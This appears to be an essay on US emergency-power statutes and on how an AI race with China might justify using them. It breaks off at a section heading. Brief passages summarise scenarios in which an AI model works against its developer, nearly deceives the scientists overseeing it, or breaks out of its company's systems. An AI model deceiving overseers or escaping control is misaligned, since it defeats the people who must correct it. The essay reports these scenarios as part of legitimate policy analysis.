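# Emergency powers justified by AI competition, and whether governments give such powers back

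## Emergency powers in US law and what they could reach in AI

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only during or because of a crisis, and that exceeds its ordinary powers. Governments have claimed such powers mostly for wars, financial panics and epidemics. Artificial intelligence is a newer justification. Many American officials describe AI development as a contest with China that one side will win. Under this view, called race framing here, delay is itself a danger, and a government can come to treat falling behind as an emergency.

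The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments rarely give back in full the powers they take in a crisis, a pattern usually called the ratchet effect. Whether powers over AI would follow this pattern depends partly on the statutes that grant them, because those statutes also set how the powers end.

Suppose a president believes a rival state is about to overtake the United States in AI. The president wants the leading chip supplier to fill the government's orders first, and wants power plants near a few very large data centers to keep running, whatever their owners had planned. The president also wants an AI developer, meaning a company that trains one of the most capable models, to put its model to work for the government.

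Four US emergency laws bear on AI, though Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 governs how a president declares a national emergency and how it ends. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 covers dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 covers American industry, and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act covers electricity.

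An important practical difference among these powers is whether the president must first declare a national emergency. IEEPA requires a declaration, but most of the DPA does not, and the Energy Department can use section 202(c) based on its own finding that electricity is short. A president could therefore get priority for chips and keep power plants open without declaring an emergency. The president would need a declaration mainly to block transactions with foreigners.

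### How a national emergency starts and stops

Declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers granted by other statutes, but the declaration alone gives no power over a chip supplier. Under the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), the president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The act does not define an emergency, so any limit on what counts as one has to come from the statute whose powers the president wants to use.

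Before using an emergency power, the president must name the legal provision that grants it, either in the emergency declaration or in a later executive order. A president can therefore start with one power and add others during the emergency without a new declaration. The president must also report to Congress how much the government spent using those powers for each six months of the emergency.

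Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless, during the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. Renewal requires no new evidence and no vote, and the act doesn't limit the number of renewals.

Congress also directed each of its houses to meet every six months and consider a vote on ending the emergency. The two houses have treated this as a chance to vote, not a duty, according to *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a procedural guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee carried out the review twice in 1980, for President Carter's emergency over Iran. Its chairman, Frank Church, had led the Senate inquiry that gave rise to the act. The research service found no public record of Congress discussing whether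 to end an emergency between then and 2005.

A resolution to end an emergency can be one sentence long. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2026), which the House passed in February 2026, only names an executive order and terminates the emergency declared in it. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has fifteen calendar days to report such a resolution, and the full chamber must vote within three more. The other chamber then follows the same timetable. These deadlines are meant to stop a minority from blocking the resolution in committee or by prolonging debate.

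A majority in either house can still switch off the fast track, because each house controls its own rules. In June 2021 the House did so for a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later the sponsor, Representative Paul Gosar, introduced the same text under a new number. The House then switched off the fast track for all resolutions to end that emergency.

The larger obstacle is the president's veto, which was not part of the act's original design. The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which passes both houses by simple majority and never goes to the president. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of mechanism, known as a legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who came from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa, to stay in the country, and the House, acting alone under a clause of the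 immigration law, had overruled the decision. The Court held that Congress must legislate to alter someone's legal rights, which means passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution under the NEA did not meet this standard because it never went to the president.

In 1985 Congress amended the act to replace the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, told colleagues that it would make little practical difference, because if both houses wanted to end an emergency and the president did not, they would reach the same impasse with either kind of resolution. That was true only because the Court had already left the concurrent resolution without legal force. Under the original act, a majority in each house could have ended the emergency over the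 president's objection.

Under the 1976 design, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency against the president's wishes, assuming every member was present. Now they must override a veto, which takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Either 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore keep an emergency in force. Absences slightly reduce the number of votes needed to override, because the two thirds is of those voting. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House vote to override the March veto was 248 to 181, 38 votes short. The Senate's override vote in October was 53 to 36, seven votes short.

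Defenders of strong emergency powers can fairly reply that changing any law over a president's objection takes a two-thirds vote, and that a president facing a fast-moving foreign threat should arguably not lose the tools to meet it whenever a bare majority objects. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary law starts with majority support, whereas Congress never votes for a national emergency. It votes years or decades earlier for the powers that an emergency makes available.

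Ending an emergency does not undo actions already taken under it. Pending cases continue, and penalties already incurred remain due. If a president used an emergency to force a foreign investor out of an AI developer, ending the emergency would not restore the investor's stake.

### IEEPA and the foreign connection

*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) places IEEPA at the center of the modern US sanctions regime. IEEPA's trigger is narrower than the NEA's. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from abroad. The quoted wording is from *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the copy of the statute kept by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions. The president must declare a national emergency about that particular threat and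 may use the powers only against it, so a president could not use an old emergency over drug smuggling to act on AI.

A rival's AI program would easily meet the requirement of a foreign source. The president first decides whether a lead in AI is "unusual and extraordinary," and courts have seldom second-guessed such judgments.

Once the emergency exists, the president may investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a wide range of transactions, according to the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). These powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". A president could use them to stop an AI developer from selling access to customers in China, or to freeze a foreign fund's stake in the developer. They would probably also allow a ban on renting chips to foreign firms. They would not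 cover an order to hand a model to the Pentagon if no foreign country or national had an interest in the deal.

"Any interest" is an easy standard to meet, however. Large AI developers have foreign customers, and some have foreign shareholders. It is unclear how far a president could use a small foreign holding to justify control over the company itself.

One of IEEPA's exceptions covers information and informational materials. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. The exception seems to cover a chatbot's answers. It is less clear whether it covers a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model uses to compute its answers.

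*Learning Resources* added another limit, holding six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority relied on the text: none of the statute's nine verbs refers to taxes or duties, and "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax". Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also wrote that a president who claims a power of vast economic importance must point to clear permission from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so this broader rule does not bind lower courts as a holding. Even so, a president who claimed that the word "compel" gave him a new power over AI developers would have difficulty persuading a court.

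### The Defense Production Act

The DPA is more useful to the president in the example because it applies to American companies. Congress passed it in 1950 for the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles are still in force. Most of those three require no declared emergency, so in everyday use the DPA is a standing law and hardly an emergency power in the strict sense.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) requires a connection to the national defense, a term Congress has widened over the years. The Conference Board, a business research group, lists energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and emergency preparedness among the things the term now covers. The Biden administration used the DPA during the infant formula shortage of 2022. AI systems for the military or for protecting the power grid would easily qualify under this definition.

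Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government compel companies to act, mainly through priority orders. A government buyer puts a rating on a contract, and the company must accept the order and fill it before its other work. The company then passes the rating on to its own suppliers so that the parts arrive on time too. Willful refusal is a crime. The use of these powers is routine, and The Conference Board notes that the Defense Department puts a DPA clause in nearly all of its eligible contracts.

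A rated order for AI chips would put a government data center ahead of cloud companies that had ordered months earlier. Those companies could not collect damages, because the DPA protects a supplier that breaks a contract to obey a rated order. The Conference Board still worries about lawsuits and strained relations with long-standing clients. Title I also binds only companies in the United States, and factories in Taiwan make many of the best AI chips. A priority order can therefore reserve chips that reach an American supplier, but it cannot make a Taiwanese factory produce more of them.

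Rated orders are harder to apply to AI models. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer that already sells access to a model would find it hard to refuse the government the same access at the same price. It could argue more persuasively that a version retrained to drop certain safeguards is a product it has never offered, or that its usage restrictions are part of its regular terms. The government could answer that the safeguards are a setting on an existing product, and that priority orders exist to override a supplier's preferences about use. This dispute became a real possibility in 2026, when the government threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

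Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could use this power to divide the whole supply of AI chips, or of electrical transformers, among users it chose. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, according to The Conference Board.

To control a civilian market in this way, the president must make two extra findings: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that there is no other way to meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition of using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The narrower reading also fits practice better,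 because the Defense Department could hardly rate almost every eligible contract if each one needed a presidential finding of scarcity. The findings might not be hard to make for AI chips, given how many buyers want the chips, but a president would have to make them openly and defend them.

In December 2026 the Interior Department issued a rule for priority and allocation orders in energy. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes the rule as an adaptation of long-standing Energy Department regulations. It took effect on publication, with public comment to follow. The congressional bill that the research service analyzed would restrict all such orders to declared emergencies and disasters.

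Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production that national defense needs. Nobody has to take the money, and Congress has to appropriate it first. The president generally has to determine beforehand that the product is essential and the help is necessary. Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one shortfall normally require an act of Congress. During a declared emergency, the president can waive the duty to notify Congress of large loans and loan guarantees.

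Title III spending already targets the electricity supply that data centers depend on. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department offered up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The department relied on a presidential determination that transformers, transmission lines and conductors are essential to the national defense. Other awards went to coal plants and a gas pipeline. Two Republican House members facing contested races stood beside cabinet secretaries at the announcements, a few weeks before the midterm elections. The projects may well be sound, but a president can call a great many things "essential to the national defense", and the administration largely chooses which projects to fund.

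Title VII contains definitions and several powers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) outlines. The government can demand information from businesses, which might include reports from an AI developer on its training runs, computing capacity or security, or a list of customers from a chip supplier. The president can also block certain foreign purchases of American companies.

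Another part of Title VII lets companies make voluntary agreements with one another under government sponsorship, with protection from antitrust law. Rival developers could use such an agreement to share findings about dangerous capabilities, or to pool computing power for a national project. This is the least coercive tool in the act, and people who want AI developers to cooperate on safety might also favor it.

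Title VII also contains the sunset clause, which ends most of the act on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. PolicyRisk's *§4564 Termination of chapter* (2026) gives that date as September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, changed it to December 11, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the bill became law in early September. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, so expiry would be a surprise.

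If the act expired, the powers to issue priority orders, allocate goods and demand information would lapse, but contracts, guarantees and other commitments made before then would continue. Four sections have no end date: the legal protection for companies that obey the act, the antitrust protection for voluntary agreements, the review of foreign purchases, and the ban on using the act for wage or price controls without Congress's consent.

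### Section 202(c) and the power plants

Electricity has its own emergency law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It applies in wartime or when the Energy Department finds an emergency, such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of electricity, generating plants, power lines or fuel. The department may then order plants to run and utilities to connect lines or deliver power, without notice or a hearing. These orders do not require a presidential declaration, so the NEA's yearly notices and fast-track votes do not apply.

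Demand from data centers fits the statute's wording well. The department could order an old coal plant to stay open because it expects AI to need more electricity than is available. It did something similar in May 2025, when it cited a risk of shortages and ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to keep running, eight days before the plant was due to close. It renewed the order in August and November.

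An order under the section that may conflict with environmental rules expires after at most 90 days, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no cap on the number of renewals. An owner who breaks an environmental rule by obeying the order is not liable. If the companies involved cannot agree on who pays, federal energy regulators set the terms.

The president in the example would soon run into the section's physical limits, because it can be used to keep an existing plant open or send power across an existing line, but not to build new ones. Orders under the section are also supposed to meet the emergency and serve the public interest. A utility ordered to supply one favored data center while its other customers lacked power would have a respectable case in court.

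### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | What it could require | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEA | The president declares a national emergency | Nothing by itself; it switches on powers in other statutes | A presidential proclamation, a missed yearly notice, or a joint resolution (two thirds of both houses to overcome a veto) |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | AI developer: cut off foreign customers or investors. Chip supplier: stop foreign sales or rentals. Utility: stop buying foreign grid equipment | The end of the declared emergency |
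| DPA, Title I | The president judges an order necessary for national defense; extra findings for control of a civilian market | AI developer: serve the government first, at least with products it already sells. Chip supplier: fill rated orders first, or ship only to approved users. Utility: put rated energy orders first | The sunset clause, now December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it |
| DPA, Title III | A presidential determination, plus money from Congress | Nothing; it pays companies to expand production | The same sunset clause, though existing contracts continue |
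| DPA, Title VII | A national defense need for information | All three: hand over information and records | The same sunset clause for information demands; no end date for voluntary agreements or review of foreign purchases |
| Section 202(c) | War, or an Energy Department finding of an electricity emergency | Utility: run plants, connect lines, deliver power. No general power over AI developers or chip suppliers | Expiry of the order, within 90 days if it may conflict with environmental rules; renewable |

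## Policy texts and scenarios: how an AI race becomes an argument for emergency powers

A president who used these laws over AI would have to explain why competition with China amounted to a crisis. Since 2024 an official commission, a former OpenAI researcher and others have offered versions of that explanation. Reduced to its steps, it runs:

1. Advanced AI will decide the balance of power between states.
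2. A rival, in practice China, is close enough to get there first.
3. Private companies and ordinary lawmaking are too slow, or too insecure, to protect the American lead.
4. The executive branch must therefore direct the industry.

Many people in Washington accept the first two steps. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire there to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. Steps 3 and 4 matter more for emergency powers, because someone can believe in the race and still want Congress or the companies to direct it.

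### The case for a government project

The most official version of this argument is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. Their first of 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. They also wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in what they called the AI ecosystem.

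DX is the higher of the two priority ratings for orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and commercial ones, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a small number of its most urgent programs. A DX rating on its orders for AI chips would put the project ahead of most other military buyers.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the reasoning behind step 1 to Reuters. He argued that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reasonable reading of history, but justifying a wartime program would require much more certainty than "often" implies.

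Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a much fuller argument in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks AI will soon do AI research itself, making years of progress in months and producing superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. In his view, a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He expects China to make a formidable effort of its own and to steal what it can from American companies.

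Aschenbrenner writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence." He thinks a private company cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without government vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of its data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner also doubts that regulation could keep up. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and someone has to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run for three months while China may be catching up. He compares this to fighting a war and expects the economy to go onto a wartime footing to make enough chips.

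His best argument for step 4 is about who should hold such power. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, a company that builds it alone gives that weapon to its chief executive. Government power is at least checked by courts, elections and officers who may refuse illegal orders. These checks have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. People who worry about a president having too much power have to explain why a chief executive with that power would be safer.

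The argument is weaker on why the power should be an *emergency* power. Aschenbrenner's main example of a government suddenly taking a threat seriously is the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of national income within weeks of the first serious alarm over COVID-19. That speed means Congress is not obviously too slow to act. He also expects Congress to fund the project and act as a check on it, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its senior officials. He thinks the companies would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), through something like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing. Little of this requires a declared emergency, though most of it requires new laws and a lot of money.

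If China can steal American models almost as soon as they exist, building them faster gains very little, and the urgent task is security. Congress could require better security by ordinary statute. Aschenbrenner would answer that only the intelligence agencies can provide the level of security required. He may be right, but agencies can protect a company without directing what it builds.

Other texts accept that there is an AI race but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. The argument in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* depends on what kind of thing AGI will be. An atomic bomb is a single product, so a state can keep it secret by controlling the whole effort. General intelligence may be more like an input that thousands of firms combine with their own tools to make different things. Most military technologies are of this second kind, and governments protect the secret parts without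 owning the industry that supplies them. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay from the Alexander Hamilton Society, draws a similar lesson from 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt armed the country by partnering with private manufacturers rather than nationalizing Detroit's factories. Once the war began, however, that partnership involved a good deal of compulsion, including priority orders of the kind that the DPA later revived.

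### How AI 2027 uses the Defense Production Act

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines step 4 in detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Early in the story an official suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers from the tech industry persuade him not to. Chinese spies then steal the weights of OpenBrain's model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and a Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people with suspect political views, as well as some AI safety sympathizers who it fears will become whistleblowers.

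The government relies on contracts until the more hopeful of the story's two endings, in which OpenBrain finds that its best model is working against it and decides to slow down. Slowing down would use up its lead over China, so the president invokes the DPA, in effect closes the AGI projects of the next five American companies, and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20 percent to 50 percent.

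The real act might not go that far. It lets the government allocate scarce supplies, but forcing a company to sell its data centers looks more like requisition, a power under the DPA that Congress let lapse in 1953. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a less direct route. A government that controlled the distribution of computing power could deny it to every large training run outside its own project, effectively banning them without nationalizing any company. She thinks a literal reading of the act allows this, but says others dispute whether it would work in practice without Congress or the courts.

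In this scenario, a single order both widens the lead over China and allows more time for safety work, two purposes that people usually argue about separately. A president who gave such an order could defend it on either ground, and could switch to the other if the first stopped persuading people. The scenario illustrates this possibility but isn't evidence of what a president will do.

### The same race as a reason for fewer rules

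The Trump administration often talks about the AI race but has mostly drawn a different conclusion from it. It published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more AI infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. Much of the first pillar is about removing regulation.

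Two of the plan's proposals do anticipate an emergency. One would have the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which would secure by contract some of what the government could compel under Title I of the DPA. The other would stop important power plants from closing early, which the Energy Department was already doing under section 202(c).

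Trump's later orders continued to pair the AI race with criticism of regulation. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state AI laws, he tied American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains" and accused his predecessor of trying to paralyze the industry. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued in June, attributed the American lead partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation.

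The June order asked developers for about a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as mainly about cybersecurity, but also meant to protect American intellectual property and the American lead. The White House insisted that it was not creating a licensing system. A conservative column in The Blaze, *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), still criticizes the order as another case of Americans delegating responsibility to a bureaucracy because China frightens them.

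By the autumn the government was using grander language. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and a government website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing had agreed three days earlier to set up a formal dialogue on AI, and that leading American companies signed a voluntary safety commitment on the day of the order. So even as it described a race, the government was willing to negotiate with China and was still asking companies to cooperate.

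In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri finds that officials and companies in both the United States and China have used the AI race mainly as an argument against rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. His examples include Vice President Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that passed the House that May but never became law. OpenAI and Google also appealed to competition when the US government asked for advice on its AI plan.

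Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real, but thinks deregulation would not help to win it, partly because leads in AI do not last. He cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The figure comes from public tests of released models up to early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models the labs held back. If he is right about leads in general, his point weakens the argument for emergency powers as much as the argument for deregulation, because step 1 depends on a lead that lasts long enough to use.

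The same AI race can justify both fewer rules and more state control. The argument for fewer rules usually assumes that regulators are slow, and the argument for state control that companies are slow or careless. A government can hold both views, because removing ordinary rules limits what officials may demand in normal times but leaves emergency law unchanged. An administration with few ordinary rules for AI developers may turn to emergency law sooner when it badly wants something from one of them. This is a conjecture, but the record of the Defense Production Act (DPA) fits it so far. The Biden administration used the act in 2023 to require safety reports from developers. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, and a year later it was threatening to use the act against Anthropic.

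### What an audience has to accept

In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde give a theory of how an issue comes to justify exceptional measures, a process they call securitization. Someone with authority presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and claims that dealing with it requires breaking the normal rules. This attempt succeeds when the relevant audience, which might be voters, a legislature or a small circle of officials, accepts that the threat justifies the measures. The theory applies to real threats as well as invented ones.

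In its recommendation on AGI, the commission asks Congress to "establish and fund" a program, which Congress would do through ordinary legislation. The commission then evokes an emergency by calling the program "Manhattan Project-like". The comparison to a secret wartime weapons program suggests an enemy and a deadline without any argument for either. "Racing to and acquiring" also implies a rival, though the recommendation does not name China or estimate how close it is to AGI.

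The next part defines AGI as systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. This conveys how much is at stake, but the thing to be protected is "U.S. AGI leadership", and losing a lead is different from ceasing to exist. The reader has to supply step 1 to connect the two. The two requests come next. Broad multiyear contracting authority would reduce Congress's yearly control over the money. The DX rating is the most exceptional measure on the list, even though it rests on a law in routine use.

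The reception looks mixed. In the theory's terms, much of the audience accepted the threat but not the proposed measure. Later White House texts describe AI as a race but do not call for a crash program. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents as an effort by 15 federal agencies, industry and the national laboratories to use AI for science. Its stated purpose is not to win a race to build AGI.

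Readings of this kind show how someone justified a policy, but not whether that justification caused it. Officials who want cheaper electricity or fewer rules for other reasons may talk about China because it persuades people, and some would do the same things without mentioning it. It is also hard to observe whether people accept the justification, a weakness that Thierry Balzacq and other scholars of securitization have stressed.

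Experiments can help show whether the public, at least, accepts arguments based on an AI race. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly varied what people read about AI and China, including a nationalist message and a warning about the risks of an arms race. Respondents tended to agree mildly that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind. They also tended to agree that it should work hard to cooperate with China, apparently seeing no conflict between the two. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not ask about emergency powers, so it gives little reason to think that talk of an AI race alone would win support for them.

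Research on terrorism comes closer to that question. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and found that people who felt more threatened were more willing to give up civil liberties for security. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to do so, however threatened they felt. AI competition differs because a rival's better model does not produce an attack that everyone can see on television. Support for strong measures might come only after a disaster, or might depend heavily on which party holds the White House.

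### What racing could do to the country that races

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the language of an AI race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), separating the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of having one. Talk alone can push developers to cut corners on safety, crowd out slower public discussion of what AI is for, and persuade a rival to start racing, which would make step 2 true because people believed it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence went further than the evidence about Chinese policy supported.

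People who believe in the race can reply that silence will not stop a rival who has already started. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and pointed out that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. This gap is large and matters for data centers, but it is weaker evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. China would want the power for its factories and cities anyway, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in cheap American electricity.

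In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. A rival that saw the United States nearing such an advantage would have reason to attack first. A government in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the system. And an advantage large enough to overpower China would also be large enough to overpower Congress, the courts and American voters, so whoever commanded the project would no longer need their consent. Someone more convinced of step 1 should therefore see more danger in step 4. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to hold off, if each could verify that the other was doing the same.

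Aschenbrenner shares the fear about domestic power, which is why he does not want to leave superintelligence with a chief executive. He relies on the checks that already restrain the American military. But emergency powers loosen some of those checks, so his answer holds only for a project that Congress and the courts can still stop. He partly concedes this, acknowledging that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project and that he would not repeat that. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of new models. Adding the board after the project had begun would mean persuading the people in charge to accept a veto. She also wants response plans for several crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

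In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that whoever wins the AI race would lose power to the system they built, because it would be smarter than they are. That conclusion depends on how hard it is to control very capable systems, which researchers still dispute. But Aguirre supports using state authority over AI. He wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI, to enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves, and to hold the makers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm.

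### Emergency authority without a rival

Aguirre's proposals rest on a different argument for strong government powers, that the technology is dangerous, which would apply even if China stopped pursuing AI. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the government should be ready to act fast. Katzke co-wrote the paper, so at least one leading critic of the race also wants the government to be able to act in an AI emergency.

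The scenarios cover three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Tests suggest it can nearly deceive the scientists overseeing it and may soon be able to break out of the company's systems. The company keeps using it because a less careful competitor might otherwise get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to call. Officials may have only days to act once they learn of the problem, and Congress could hardly write a law in that time.

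This is a serious argument, and in one respect it is better than the argument from the race, because a model copying itself onto other computers is an emergency in the ordinary sense, while a country usually falls behind slowly. The competition in the scenario is between companies, and it could occur inside a country with no foreign rival. Aschenbrenner makes the related argument that commercial pressure could push every American lab to rush, and that only a government could make them slow down together.

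Wasil and colleagues mostly recommend preparation, however. They want regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with AI experts, inspectors inside the companies, drills and a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies. Governments can do nearly all of this under ordinary law. They also recommend "red lines" that would set out in advance when an emergency plan takes effect. Criteria set in advance could also help end an emergency. Officials could say, for instance, that the authority lasts until the company has shut the model down and accounted for every copy.

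Some AI emergencies would have no clear end. Nobody can recall stolen weights once an adversary has copied them, and a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous. Even for these emergencies, Congress could pass a law now that lets an agency halt a training run for a fixed number of days, on stated evidence and subject to review by a judge. Supporters of broad emergency powers would object that the next crisis may not fit the law's wording, which is the usual reason for leaving such laws vague. The disagreement is over whether a missed emergency or a misused power would be worse, and if an AI escapes control, a missed emergency could be irreversible.

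### Why a power based on the race might not lapse

A race for leadership in AI has no agreed finish, whereas a war usually ends on a day that both sides can name. The White House does not describe a finish either. Trump said he was creating his "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports. A government can justify another year of emergency by the need either to catch up or to keep its lead. Reaching AGI might serve as a finish line if people could agree on what it is. *Situational Awareness* does describe an end to the crisis, after which companies would be free to develop civilian uses of superintelligence, but the government would keep the military uses. So even a plan meant to be temporary leaves a residual power, meaning a part of the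 crisis power that outlasts the crisis. Keeping that power might be sensible, as it was for nuclear weapons.

Much of the evidence about the rival is secret. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission heard 59 witnesses in public, but it also received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a classified annex. Claims about Chinese spies inside American labs are even harder for outsiders to check. Governments have good reasons for secrecy, since revealing what they know about a rival's models could reveal how they know it. But a legislator who wants to end an emergency has to argue in public that the threat has passed, while an official who wants to keep it can appeal to evidence that most voters will never see. Secret evidence can also correct a scare. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961,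 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few, but the American missile buildup continued.

The government also depends on a handful of companies for the most capable models, so a developer with something the Pentagon needs can bargain. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard cites the tacit knowledge of a lab's researchers as a limit on coercion. Officials can seize a data center more easily than they can make its staff do good research. A government in that position might give up a power that gains it little, or keep it because it has no other leverage. The companies have their own reasons to keep a sense of crisis alive, since a company that gets chips, electricity or legal protection because of an emergency has little reason to ask for the emergency to end. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has urged Congress and the administration to deal with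 what he calls a "strategic compute shortage" for national defense.

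## Theory: why crisis powers might last, and why they might not

A company that profits from an emergency has a reason to want it to continue, but so do many others. Higgs turned this observation into a general theory of why governments keep some of the powers they take in a crisis. His critics, most of them legal scholars, think courts and legislatures can take back the powers they lend. Neither side had AI in mind, but both make claims about the institutions that would have to end an AI emergency.

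### Higgs's five phases

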